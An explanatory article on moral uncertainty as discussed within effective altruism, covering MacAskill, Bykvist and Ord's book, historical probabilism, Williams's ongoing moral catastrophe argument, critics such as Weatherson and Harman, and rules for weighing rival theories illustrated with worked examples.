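# Moral uncertainty in effective altruism: acting on moral views that may be wrong

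## What is moral uncertainty, and how did effective altruists come to it?

Effective altruism is a field of research into which uses of money and time do the most good, and a social movement of people who try to act on the findings. It began at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd also started 80,000 Hours there, which gives careers advice. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) dates the name to December 2011, when seventeen people chose it for the new Centre for Effective Altruism. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, counts tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. Their causes include malaria and other diseases of poverty, factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of artificial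 intelligence (AI). AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but global health has received much more money for years, as Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre, said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

Several people who built effective altruism have also worked on the question of what a person should do when she does not know which moral view is correct.

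### Alice's £20

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the case of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows every relevant fact about what the money would do, she may not know whether she must buy the nets or may go out to dinner, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

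Alice is morally uncertain because she does not know what is right even though she knows all the relevant facts. If she were unsure whether the nets would reach the village, or whether families would sleep under them, her uncertainty would be empirical. A field survey could reduce that uncertainty, but not her uncertainty about what she owes to strangers.

The same practical question can raise both factual and moral doubt. *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill's Oxford doctoral thesis (2014), gives the example of killing animals for meat. One person may hesitate because she does not know how much pain animals feel, while another may know everything about their biology and psychology and still be unsure whether their pain matters morally. Roughly, moral doubt is what would remain if we knew all the facts. People usually have both kinds of doubt at once, and it can be hard to say how much of their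 hesitation comes from each.

Moral uncertainty also arises in politics. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do. It would make people alive now worse off and people in the future, on balance, better off. The ministers could still be unsure whether to pass the tax, because they do not know how to weigh future people against present ones.

### The basic terms

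A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. Alice might have a credence of 0.4 that she must give the £20 away and 0.6 that she may keep it. Hardly anyone has moral beliefs that exact. MacAskill and colleagues use numbers for convenience and think their arguments would still hold with vaguer credences. They also leave open whether the relevant credences are the ones a person has or the ones she ought to have.

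These credences are in moral theories, which may be complete systems or single claims, such as that killing is no worse than letting die. Each theory assesses the available options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Some theories only rank the options, while others also specify how much better one option is than another. The book treats an option as permissible under a theory when no available alternative is more choiceworthy. That definition fits awkwardly with the common thought that giving would be better than dining but is not required, a complication the book addresses separately.

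The authors use a separate word, "appropriate", for the choice that makes sense given the doubt. One option is more appropriate than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. The appropriate option can differ from the right one. Suppose that every theory Alice finds at all plausible tells her to keep a certain promise, and that all of them are mistaken. Keeping the promise is then wrong, but it is still appropriate, because a conscientious person with Alice's beliefs would keep it.

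Of the moral theories that people give credence to, utilitarianism is the simplest to state: the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Deontologists think that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would lead to a better outcome. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so it is not bad in itself if a happy person never comes to exist. Some views give weight to the welfare of animals, though their supporters disagree about which animals to include. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) distinguishes three versions of utilitarianism: one that covers only humans, one that includes pigs but treats clams as negligible, and one that covers all animals. These positions can overlap; a deontologist, for example, may also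 think it wrong to eat pork.

### Why the ranking of causes raises the question

Effective altruists make a practice of choosing between causes, such as a malaria charity and a campaign against battery cages. That choice requires deciding how much a hen matters, which someone who runs a malaria charity never has to do. MacAskill describes effective altruists as neutral between causes, meaning that they are open in principle to working on any problem and choose only by how much good they can do, as long as the means violate nobody's rights.

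His own figures show how soon the test depends on disputed values. By his count, in 2016 the movement protected 6.5 million children from malaria with bed nets and spared 360 million hens from life in a cage, or about 55 hens for each child. If the welfare of hens has no moral weight, the nets achieved far more. They still achieved more if sparing one hen is worth a hundredth as much as protecting one child, but at a tenth, sparing the hens achieved over five times as much as the nets. Research on how hens experience confinement would narrow the range, but it would leave open how much a hen's suffering counts against a child's. This is the same kind of doubt Alice has, with much more money involved.

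Future people raise a similar difficulty. A pandemic that killed everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing. If their lives would have been good and their absence is a loss, preventing such a pandemic matters far more than preventing one that leaves a few million survivors to rebuild. On a person-affecting view, people who never exist are not harmed, so the gap between the two disasters is much smaller. Two donors who agree on the probability of each pandemic and the cost of every countermeasure could still rank the causes differently.

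The definition of effective altruism doesn't settle these matters either. MacAskill's version adopts, as a working assumption, the view that the good consists of wellbeing and that each person's wellbeing counts equally. This excludes, for now, the ideas that art or biodiversity is valuable in itself and that compatriots count for more than foreigners. But the definition deliberately leaves open the ethics of creating new people and how much weight to give different creatures, the questions that most affect how causes compare. It is broad enough for people with different moral views to work together (though the movement may be less neutral in practice), but it doesn't help them decide how to divide money among causes.

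### From the confessional to Oxford

Catholic theologians argued about moral doubt for centuries before anyone connected it with charity evaluation. In 1577, Bartolomé de Medina defended what came to be called probabilism, the view that a person may act on a well-supported opinion even if the opposite opinion has better support. Many Jesuits adopted the doctrine, and Blaise Pascal attacked them for it in his *Provincial Letters* of 1657. Pascal sided with the Jansenists, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, thought that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. A Jansenist would have told Alice to buy the nets, while a probabilist would have let her dine if some respectable authority allowed it. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori settled on a compromise, equiprobabilism, which permits the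 lenient opinion only where it is about as probable as the strict one.

Probabilism partly resembles the modern debate. *Probabilism reconsidered*, an article in the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, argues that the doctrine began as an answer to the question of how much weight an expert should give to his peers' opinions when he advises laymen. That is a question about deference, whereas Alice has no confessor advising her. Probabilism later dropped out of view. The *Conclusion* to an Oxford history of the doctrine attributes this to Liguori's compromise, the waning influence of the Roman Curia in the nineteenth century and the triumph of Cartesian ideas about knowledge.

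English-speaking philosophers took up the problem again from the 1970s, often in connection with abortion, where a person may think that a foetus probably lacks full moral status and still worry about being wrong. Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) was the turning point and the first modern book on the subject. Jacob Ross in 2006 and Andrew Sepielli in 2009 developed the approach further. All three defended versions of the idea that a person should consider how much is at stake on each theory as well as how likely the theory is to be true, much as she would with a physical risk. This work all came from outside effective altruism, which did not yet exist under that name.

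The Oxford strand started separately. Newberry and Ord report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested imagining a parliament of delegates from rival moral theories in 2006, and then worked on the idea with Ord. Bostrom (2009) gave an early public sketch of it in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. He thought people were overconfident about morality, and he doubted that they could simply apply the standard theory of rational choice to their moral doubts. One of his examples compares two kinds of utilitarianism, one that aims to raise total happiness and one that aims to raise average happiness. An act adds 5 units to the total but lowers the average by 2, as can happen when a new person is happy but less happy than those already alive. Bostrom did not know how confident in the total view someone must be before she should go ahead. He offered the parliament as a metaphor, which he and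 Ord did not think was "literally and exactly correct".

MacAskill came to the subject through Ord, and writes in his thesis acknowledgements that he would not have had the confidence to pursue it without their first meeting, which lasted five hours and took place in a graveyard at St Edmund Hall, Oxford. The philosophy and the movement developed among the same people. MacAskill also thanks Nick Beckstead, Michelle Hutchinson and Andreas Mogensen, who, like Ord, had helped choose the name "effective altruism" a little over two years earlier. In the thesis, the person with £20 is MacAskill himself. Alice replaced him in the 2020 book, which he wrote with Ord and Krister Bykvist, one of his two thesis supervisors. The three found only one book and fewer than twenty articles in the earlier modern literature that treated the topic at length. Their default rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness,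 which means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness after weighting each theory by one's credence in it. They depart from this rule when theories do not provide the numbers needed to calculate that average.

### Being unsure, acting on doubt and staying open

People who call for moral humility often fail to distinguish three claims: that we should be uncertain about morality, that this uncertainty should affect what we do, and that we should be willing to revise our moral views. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject another.

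The claim that we should be morally uncertain is about belief, and a reader could accept it without accepting any claim about how to act. MacAskill and colleagues argue for it briefly, citing the difficulty of ethics, the disagreement among thoughtful people and the general human tendency to overconfidence, and spend most of the book on action. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, rejects "Uncertaintism", her term for the view that a person's moral credences bear on how she should act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with Brian Weatherson and others as "externalists", who hold that the moral truth, together with a person's beliefs or evidence about ordinary facts, determines what she ought to do. If Alice does have a duty to give, then on this view she ought to give, however small her credence in that duty, though an externalist need not think her foolish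 for being unsure.

Conversely, a person might agree that moral doubt should guide action wherever it exists, yet have almost no moral doubt herself. The rules for handling doubt would be sound for her, but she would rarely need them.

Openness to revision is a willingness to change one's moral views later, and a person can act on moral doubt without it. Suppose that Alice, unable to make up her mind, buys two nets and a cheaper supper every month for the rest of her life and never reconsiders the question. A convinced utilitarian, by contrast, might give away all that utilitarianism demands while reading its critics carefully and intending to change course if one persuades him. The two attitudes support each other, because when credences guide action, an argument that shifts them can change which option is best. MacAskill devotes the last chapter of his thesis to the value of moral philosophy,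 and the book has a chapter on moral information, meaning any argument, experience or intuition that should change a person's credence in a basic moral claim. But an externalist also has reason to keep inquiring, since inquiry may lead her to the truth on which her duties depend.

Effective altruists usually speak of openness in general terms. *Effective altruism in depth* recommends a "scout mindset", a readiness to change one's mind in response to evidence and reason, and adds that even the movement's principles, including impartiality, could change. Revising a factual belief is easier than revising a principle. A grantmaker who drops a health programme after a disappointing trial has changed her mind about what the programme does, but she may never have asked whether she is right about whose health matters.

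## Why doubt one's moral views, and should the doubt affect action?

Advice on acting under moral doubt would be of little use to anyone with good grounds for near-certainty about one moral view, so MacAskill and colleagues start by arguing for doubt. They claim only that we should be at least moderately unsure of contentious moral propositions. We can still be very confident that killing an innocent adult is wrong, other things being equal, because most people agree that it is.

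### Difficulty, disagreement and overconfidence

One reason for doubt is that ethics is hard. Someone who wants to know whether it is good to create happy people has to keep many arguments in mind, compare her intuitions about a range of imagined cases, and decide how far a theory's simplicity makes up for conclusions that seem wrong. A mistake in any of these steps can change her answer. Her upbringing, friends and interests also bias her, and her temperament may too. For example, she may favour utilitarianism because she likes to quantify things, or reject it because she finds numbers cold. People rarely notice such biases in themselves, and psychologists have found that learning about a bias often fails to correct it and sometimes makes it worse.

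People who are equally intelligent and well read, and who have thought about a moral question for equally long, often disagree. At least one of them has made a mistake or lacks some argument, experience or intuition that would change her mind, and neither can assume that it is the other. MacAskill and colleagues compare this to an example from the literature on disagreement, in which two people add up a restaurant bill in their heads and get different totals. Each should think it quite likely that she made the mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because the diners agree about how to add, whereas a utilitarian and a Kantian disagree partly about what counts as evidence, such as how much weight to give an intuition about a bizarre case. Neither can show, without relying on disputed standards, that the other is as reliable as she is. This weakens the case for giving both views equal weight,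 but it hardly justifies near-certainty in either, since other thoughtful people also dispute each side's standards of evidence.

The remaining argument for doubting one's moral views comes from psychological research on overconfidence. In the cited studies, people who said they were 98 per cent sure of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Those who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19 per cent of the time, and those who put it at one in a million, 13 per cent. In a 1960 study of hard-to-spell words, people who called themselves 100 per cent certain were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Most experts were as overconfident as laypeople.

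These figures may not carry over to ethics. The experimenters in the spelling study could calculate an error rate because they could check answers against a dictionary, and moral philosophy has no equivalent. The necessity of fundamental moral truths, which has been offered as the explanation, doesn't account for this difficulty, because the truths of arithmetic are also necessary and a psychologist can easily score people's confidence in their sums. One proposed substitute for an answer key is to look at changes of mind. Someone who is 99 per cent confident in utilitarianism and becomes an egalitarian a year later was probably overconfident. A single case is weak evidence, though, because the later view may be the mistaken one. Disagreement offers a better check. If the utilitarians, Kantians and virtue theorists in a philosophy department are each 99 per cent sure of their own theory, at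 most one group can be right, so many of them are overconfident whichever theory is true.

Overconfidence may also be worse in ethics than elsewhere. Researchers have found more of it on emotionally charged political issues. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris 2018), MacAskill adds that people reason especially badly about probabilities when they get no feedback. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but people get no such feedback on their moral views about animals. These points support lowering one's confidence in contested moral claims, though not cutting every 98 per cent to 70. They also leave open which rival views should become more credible as a result.

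### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

History suggests that whole societies can be badly wrong without knowing it. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that ours probably is. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale and widely shared wrongdoing. American slavery was one, and he thinks the blame extended to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

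Williams's inductive argument is that almost every past society did terrible things that many of its members sincerely thought right. The Romans prided themselves on being civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. Like us, they could see how much progress they had made but not how much remained. Williams adds that a generation free of serious moral errors would probably have been raised by people who made very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

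The argument can consistently rely on our own values to call the Romans wrong while giving us reason to distrust those values, because it concludes only that some of them are mistaken. We can be sure about slavery while doubting others. A more serious problem is that any society would find fault with its predecessors if it judged them by its own standards, even if values had merely drifted without improving. The historical record therefore cannot establish by itself that there has been moral progress. But if values merely drift, someone confident in her moral views has even less reason to trust the ones she happened to inherit.

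The other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. Suppose we are 95 per cent confident that legal abortion is not a catastrophe, and equally confident about the high rate of imprisonment, the neglect of world poverty and twelve other practices. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all fifteen are correct is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. At least one of the practices would then be more likely than not to be a catastrophe, even though we had good reason to be confident about each.

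Williams considers his figures conservative, partly because some of the possible errors exclude each other. For example, a society might punish criminals far too harshly or far too leniently, but not both. Fifteen mutually exclusive errors, each with a probability of 5 per cent, would give a 75 per cent chance of some catastrophe, compared with 54 per cent if the errors were independent. But moral errors may also occur together. If all fifteen judgements depended on one idea about who counts morally, so that they were either all right or all wrong, the chance of any catastrophe would be only 5 per cent. The 46 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore better taken as an illustration of how small doubts add up than as an estimate.

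Williams's examples show how hard it is to guard against every possible moral catastrophe. If fetuses have the same right to life as adults, the United States has permitted the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If consciousness is what matters, and a pig has even a hundredth as much as a human, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is also a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter, a culture that teaches women to continue accidental pregnancies has needlessly disrupted about a million lives a year. There may also be errors that nobody has thought of. Williams mentions the possibility that every human brain contains a second consciousness that takes orders from the first.

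For this reason he sees serious limits to hedging against particular wrongs. Someone who is unsure about animals can become vegan, but a country that is unsure about foreign wars has no safe course, because it may be fighting too many or failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends that society speed up its intellectual progress and stay able to change course. As an example of what to avoid, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. He thinks that ending an unknown catastrophe could warrant sacrifices as large as those made in a war, perhaps including less privacy and less medical care for the dying. He admits that these measures might later need to be reversed, which is a good reason to be wary of the more drastic ones.

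Effective altruists still use the argument. A post on the movement's forum, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, recommends Williams's paper, although its author believes in the possibility mainly because they are convinced that factory farming is already such a catastrophe. MacAskill discusses the same worry in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, and the accompanying article uses Immanuel Kant as its example. Kant was an early supporter of universal democracy and international cooperation, but he also thought that women had no place in civil society, that illegitimate children should have less legal protection, and that some races had more moral worth than others.

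MacAskill suggests judging moral theories partly by the bold claims their supporters made against the common sense of their time. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, both utilitarians, do well on this test because they argued for women's votes and education and for liberal attitudes to sex. He grants that the sample is small. The test also depends on how far past philosophers agreed with present-day values, so it is less reliable if our descendants will be horrified by those values.

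### Risotto, medicine and moral risk

A person could accept all of this and still act on her favourite moral theory as if it were certain. MacAskill calls this the "football fan" way of deciding, because people pick a theory as they might pick a team, and then do whatever it implies. People do not treat ordinary risks this way. Even if a beer were very likely to be delicious, hardly anyone would drink it if it had a one in a hundred chance of being poisoned.

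In the simplest case MacAskill and colleagues give, Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto, which she would enjoy equally. She thinks it most plausible that animal welfare has no moral value, in which case she has no moral reason to prefer either dish. But she has some credence in the view that it does have value, in which case the risotto is more choiceworthy. The risotto is therefore better on one view and worse on none, which in decision theory means that it dominates the foie gras. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be inappropriate for Jane to order the foie gras, whether or not eating it is actually wrong, because she would be running a moral risk for no gain.

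Dominance requires very few assumptions. It applies even if Jane's credence in the value of animal welfare is tiny, and it doesn't require comparing how much is at stake on the two views. But it settles few real choices. If Jane thought she had a duty to please a host who had cooked the foie gras, then on at least one view she would have a moral reason against choosing the risotto, and she would have to weigh that reason against the risk to the animals.

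An example adapted from the philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates choices in which every option has a drawback. A doctor called Susan does not know which of two conditions her patient has and thinks them equally likely. Each condition has a drug that would cure it completely but would kill a patient with the other condition. A third drug would almost completely cure him in either case. Susan should give him the third drug, even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

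In the moral version, "Susan and the Medicine II", Susan is unsure about value rather than the diagnosis. She has two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte, and one vial of a drug. If she gives Anne the whole vial, Anne will survive with a disability, at half her healthy level of welfare. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will be completely cured. If she splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half their healthy level of welfare. Susan is certain that she should maximize total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it has the same value as a human being's. She has no time to think further.

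| Option | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | If chimpanzee welfare has no value | If chimpanzee welfare has full value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it all to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 (permissible) | 50 (extremely wrong) |
| Split it | 49 | 49 | 49 (slightly wrong) | 98 (slightly wrong) |
| Give it all to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 (extremely wrong) | 100 (permissible) |

Splitting the drug is wrong on both theories, so Susan would never do it if she cared only about her chance of acting rightly. But it falls short of the best option by only one or two points, while each alternative has an even chance of falling short by fifty. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that she should split the drug and that anything else would be morally reckless, even if chimpanzees do have full value and the right act is therefore to give everything to Charlotte. These two theories are easy to compare because they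 differ only about Charlotte, but most pairs of theories are much harder to compare.

The case also shows why this account distinguishes the appropriate option from the right one. If "Susan ought to split the drug" meant that splitting was morally right, it would contradict both of the theories she finds plausible, and she would have to give them up, which she has no reason to do. On this account, the "ought" may instead be a higher-level moral one, or it may be about rationality, meaning what someone who cares about avoiding wrongs, and cares more about avoiding serious ones, would choose given her beliefs.

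Some philosophers hold that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong, and Susan knows that splitting the drug is wrong. One reply is that a conscientious person never does what she believes to be wrong when she could instead do something she believes to be right. Susan has no such alternative, because she has a credence of only 0.5 that each of the other options is right.

### The case for simply doing what is right

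In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral recklessness. In his first example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. In his second, Martha wants steak for dinner. She has studied the arguments about eating meat and concluded, correctly in the story, that it is permissible, but she isn't completely certain. Weatherson thinks Carla does something seriously wrong if she uses the bottle, because she might poison people whose lives she knows are valuable. Martha knows what happens to cows, and he thinks the mere chance that eating them is immoral should not change what she does. He admits that this view is not intuitive.

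Weatherson also finds a flaw in the most obvious principle for letting moral doubt affect action, that it is wrong to do something that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. Suppose Martha is almost sure that eating the steak is permissible, and she accepts the principle. She can deduce from her slight doubt that eating it is wrong, so she can no longer be almost sure that it is permissible. Any doubt would turn into certainty that the act was wrong, which is absurd. MacAskill and colleagues avoid the problem by calling a risky act inappropriate instead of wrong. Weatherson considers a similar move, calling the act irrational, but it doesn't sound right to him that Martha could be irrational without being in any way immoral. MacAskill and colleagues' answer is that she would fall short of one virtue, because she would be doing what a morally conscientious person with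 her beliefs would not do.

Harman's objection, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, is about blame. In one of her examples, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a conservative speaker, he has a credence of 0.1 that teaching a woman to drive is a grave moral wrong. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, a rule that weighs credences by stakes implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks that he should keep it, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't. Harman's more extreme case is Max, who works for the Mafia and is sincerely convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people. If what Max should do, given his state of mind, depends on his moral credences, then he acts as he should and is not to blame, but Harman thinks he is clearly to blame.

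Harman applies her externalist view to Bernard, a slaveholder who is 90 per cent sure that he must beat slaves who disobey and 10 per cent sure that doing so is deeply wrong. Both sides agree that he should stop. Those who think moral credences should guide action can point to his 10 per cent credence that the beatings are deeply wrong. Harman says he should stop because he knows he is beating captive people, whatever he thinks about its morality.

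MacAskill and colleagues reply that certainty alone does not excuse anyone. Susan has an excuse for doing something slightly wrong because she has done her best to find out what is right. But Harman also imagines a version of Max who has thought an ordinary amount about morality, listened to the objections and decided that his critics are soft. MacAskill and colleagues can still say that his values are terrible, since their view lets us judge separately whether a person cares about the right things. It is less clear that this judgment captures how much he is to blame for the killings.

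In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), Sepielli answers Harman by focusing on the credences a person ought to have, given her evidence, instead of those she happens to have. On that version, Bob's credence of 0.1 would count for little if a few speeches were poor grounds for it. This seems the most promising reply. The Susan case is persuasive partly because both of her theories are respectable, unlike the view that tempts Bob. But a rule based on the credences people ought to have is harder to follow, because someone with badly distorted credences will often not realize it.

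Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, questions the comparison between moral and factual doubt. In his example, someone about to give a friend pills may have no way of finding out whether they are painkillers or rat poison. He argues that moral facts, by contrast, are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. But that may not help a person who has to act now. It is also possible in principle to work out whether a large number is prime, yet someone who has to bet on it within a minute, without a calculator, can only go by the odds.

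MacAskill and colleagues extend the Susan case in a way that poses a problem for all three critics. Suppose Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self, who has thought about chimpanzees for years, setting out her conclusions and reasons. It seems clear that she should buy the letter, read it and then choose which patient to treat based on it. But on either theory this is slightly worse than treating the right patient and keeping the $5. Someone who holds that Susan ought simply to do what is right, and that no other sense of "ought" matters, cannot explain why she should buy the letter.

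### Caring about right and wrong as such

Weatherson also makes an argument about motives. A good person dives into a river because a child is drowning, and does not need the extra thought that rescuing children is right. Weatherson takes this idea from the philosopher Michael Smith, who called it a fetish to care only about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Martha does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in the story she has no duty to. Her only reason to refuse the steak would be a concern for morality as such, which Weatherson thinks is a bad motive.

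Weatherson supports this with a case about self-interest. A man who is unmoved by paintings gives a little credence to the theory that appreciating beauty is in itself part of a good life. Weatherson thinks it would be perverse for him to stop at a gallery on his way home just in case the theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that the example works only because a visit takes time that he could spend more pleasantly. If he had two equally long and easy ways home, and one passed great architecture, they say he should take that one. They also describe Rebecca, who is evenly split between the view that a good life is a pleasant one and the view that it consists in self-realization. By giving up one cocktail and one morning's contemplation, she could have nearly all the pleasure of a decadent life and nearly all the achievement of a secluded, studious one. It seems sensible for her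 to take that middle path, and nobody would call her a fetishist for doing so.

Their direct reply is that a good person wants to keep her promises and relieve suffering for their own sake, and also wants to avoid doing wrong. They hold that someone without the second concern would have a serious defect, because if she had never cared about fish and an argument persuaded her that fish matter morally, she would have no motive to start caring about them. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, denies both that acting on moral doubt requires a concern with rightness as such and that such a concern is bad. He adds that the quality of a person's motives does not settle what she should do.

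Weatherson narrows the dispute by allowing that a person may avoid an act because it might be cowardly, be free-riding, or break the Golden Rule. These are more specific moral ideas than wrongness. MacAskill and his co-authors point out that one can be unsure about such things too, for example about whether kindness matters more than honesty, and that the same methods for weighing doubts would apply. Weatherson answers that reasons of this kind are often weak. Eating meat that someone else has killed might be a little cowardly, but this is easily outweighed. That may be enough to defend Martha, who wants the steak, but not Jane, who would enjoy the risotto just as much and has nothing to set against even a weak reason.

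### Doubt about how to handle doubt

If someone who is unsure about morality needs a rule for acting on her doubts, she may also doubt that rule and need another, and so on. Sepielli (2018) counts this regress among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

Weatherson describes an agent who is divided between three moral theories and is seriously considering three options. Option B has a 0.6 chance of being permissible, C a 0.5 chance and D a 0.4 chance. When she averages each option's moral value across the theories, the order reverses, with B at −8, C at −7 and D at −1. Lockhart's rule is to do what is most probably permissible, which favours B, while Sepielli's is to maximize expected moral value, which favours D. She cannot decide between the two rules, so she avoids whatever either of them ranks last and does C. Weatherson argues that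 every theorist has to hold people to some standard that they might sincerely reject. He thinks that the standard may as well be the moral truth, since people are no more likely to accept a technical rule about uncertainty.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that the idea of an endless regress rests on a confusion. A person may be able to be unsure at any given level, but it does not follow that she could be unsure at every level at once. People have trouble even understanding what doubt at the fourth level would be. They sketch a procedure in which a person moves up the levels until she reaches one about which she is certain, then follows the theory she finds there. They admit that the procedure has problems. It gives no answer to someone who is unsure at every level, and it lets a person act on a theory only when she is fully certain of it.

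They also agree with Weatherson that some standard must apply to people whether or not they believe in it. They disagree with him about the level at which it applies, and the regress does not show that this is the level of first-order moral theories. The doctor with the three drugs may be unsure which theory of rational choice is correct, which raises the same regress, but nobody would conclude that she may ignore the chance of killing her patient.

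### What if there are no moral facts?

The arguments so far mostly assume that there are moral truths to be wrong about. Williams says he is writing for fellow moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Anti-realists deny this, and those within effective altruism have drawn opposite conclusions about moral uncertainty.

Some reject the idea of moral uncertainty altogether. If moral views are preferences, two people who disagree about tax avoidance are like two people who disagree about whether coriander tastes good. Neither is mistaken, so the disagreement gives neither of them a reason for doubt. It is also unclear what someone with a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism would be 40% confident of.

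An anti-realist could be wrong about anti-realism. Suppose she gives realism a probability p, and that nothing matters if it is false. An act that would have value V if realism is true then has an expected value of p × V + (1 − p) × 0, or pV. However small p is, her options rank in the same order as if she were certain of realism, so she may as well act as a realist. She can reply that things can matter without moral facts, since she still cares about suffering. Or she can say that she has no idea which realist theory would be true, so every theory on which happiness is good is cancelled out by an opposite theory on which it is bad. The second reply works only if she finds the two theories equally likely, and it is hard to see why she should.

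Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that the objection from this view is a problem for the view itself, because people plainly are morally uncertain and non-cognitivists have difficulty explaining how. For example, a person may be only slightly inclined to think abortion wrong and yet think that, if it is wrong, it is very wrong. Disapproval that varies only in strength does not seem able to represent both judgements. Critics of acting on moral doubt also face metaethical problems. Weatherson would like his position to be compatible with a robust moral realism, but says he does not know how to show that it is.

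Other anti-realists make room for moral uncertainty by treating it as uncertainty about a person's own values. These are better understood as her idealized values, meaning what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed, than as the values she will hold in future. Her future values might change because she grows rich or makes new friends, and she may see no reason to defer to such changes. She can be wrong about her idealized values if, for example, she has overlooked an argument or failed to notice that two of her convictions conflict. Other people's disagreement then becomes evidence again, at least when they are similar enough to her that the arguments that persuade them would persuade her too.

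This restores much of what the realist had, but perhaps not all of it. There may be no single set of values that a person would reach, because the result could depend on which arguments she heard first, whom she talked to and when she decided to stop. At some point she may also have to commit to a principle that no discovery forces her to accept. If Susan would eventually reach one firm view about chimpanzees, her even split is a guess about what that view would be, and dividing the drug is a hedge against guessing wrong. If her reflections could equally well end in either place, she has no mistake to hedge against, and dividing the drug is a compromise between two things she cares about.

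## How can rival moral theories be weighed against one another?

Someone who accepts that her moral doubts should affect her choices still needs a way to turn conflicting verdicts into one decision. Newberry and Ord compare the main proposals using a case they call "Kira's Dinner". Kira is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among three versions of utilitarianism, which differ over which animals count, and a deontological view that forbids eating pork. Utilitarianism permits only the best option, so the version that counts only humans forbids even the harmless curry, because Kira would enjoy the pie more.

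| Dish | Only humans count (40%) | Pigs count, clams are negligible (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible |

My Favourite Theory is the rule of following the theory one has the most credence in. For Kira that is human-only utilitarianism, so she orders the pork pie, although she is 60 per cent sure that doing so is wrong. My Favourite Option is the rule of choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible. The linguine has a 50 per cent chance of being permissible (30 plus 20), against 40 for the pie and 30 for the curry, so she orders the linguine.

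If Kira maximizes expected choiceworthiness, she also considers how much is at stake on each theory. Newberry and Ord put no figures on the stakes, but they think she would plausibly choose the curry, because her choice of dinner is a serious matter on every view except the human-only one, where it affects only her own pleasure and matters little.

The harm to the pig and the ban on pork rule out the pie if they are grave enough, but they do not help Kira choose between the linguine and the curry. For a rough calculation, suppose that the linguine would give her one more unit of pleasure than the curry, and that the harm to the clams, if clams count, is h units. The expected advantage of the linguine is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − h) + 0.2 × 0, or 0.8 − 0.1h. Even though Kira has a credence of only 0.1 that clams matter, the curry is the better choice if h is more than 8, which means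 that the harm to the clams would be more than eight times the pleasure she gives up.

### How many theories is utilitarianism?

My Favourite Theory is easy to apply and does not require comparing what is at stake on different theories. Its main weakness is that the result depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in egoism, the view that she should pursue only her own good. If she finds ten versions of utilitarianism equally plausible and splits her credence among them, each gets 0.09 and egoism becomes her favourite theory. The rule may then require an act that she is 90 per cent sure is wrong.

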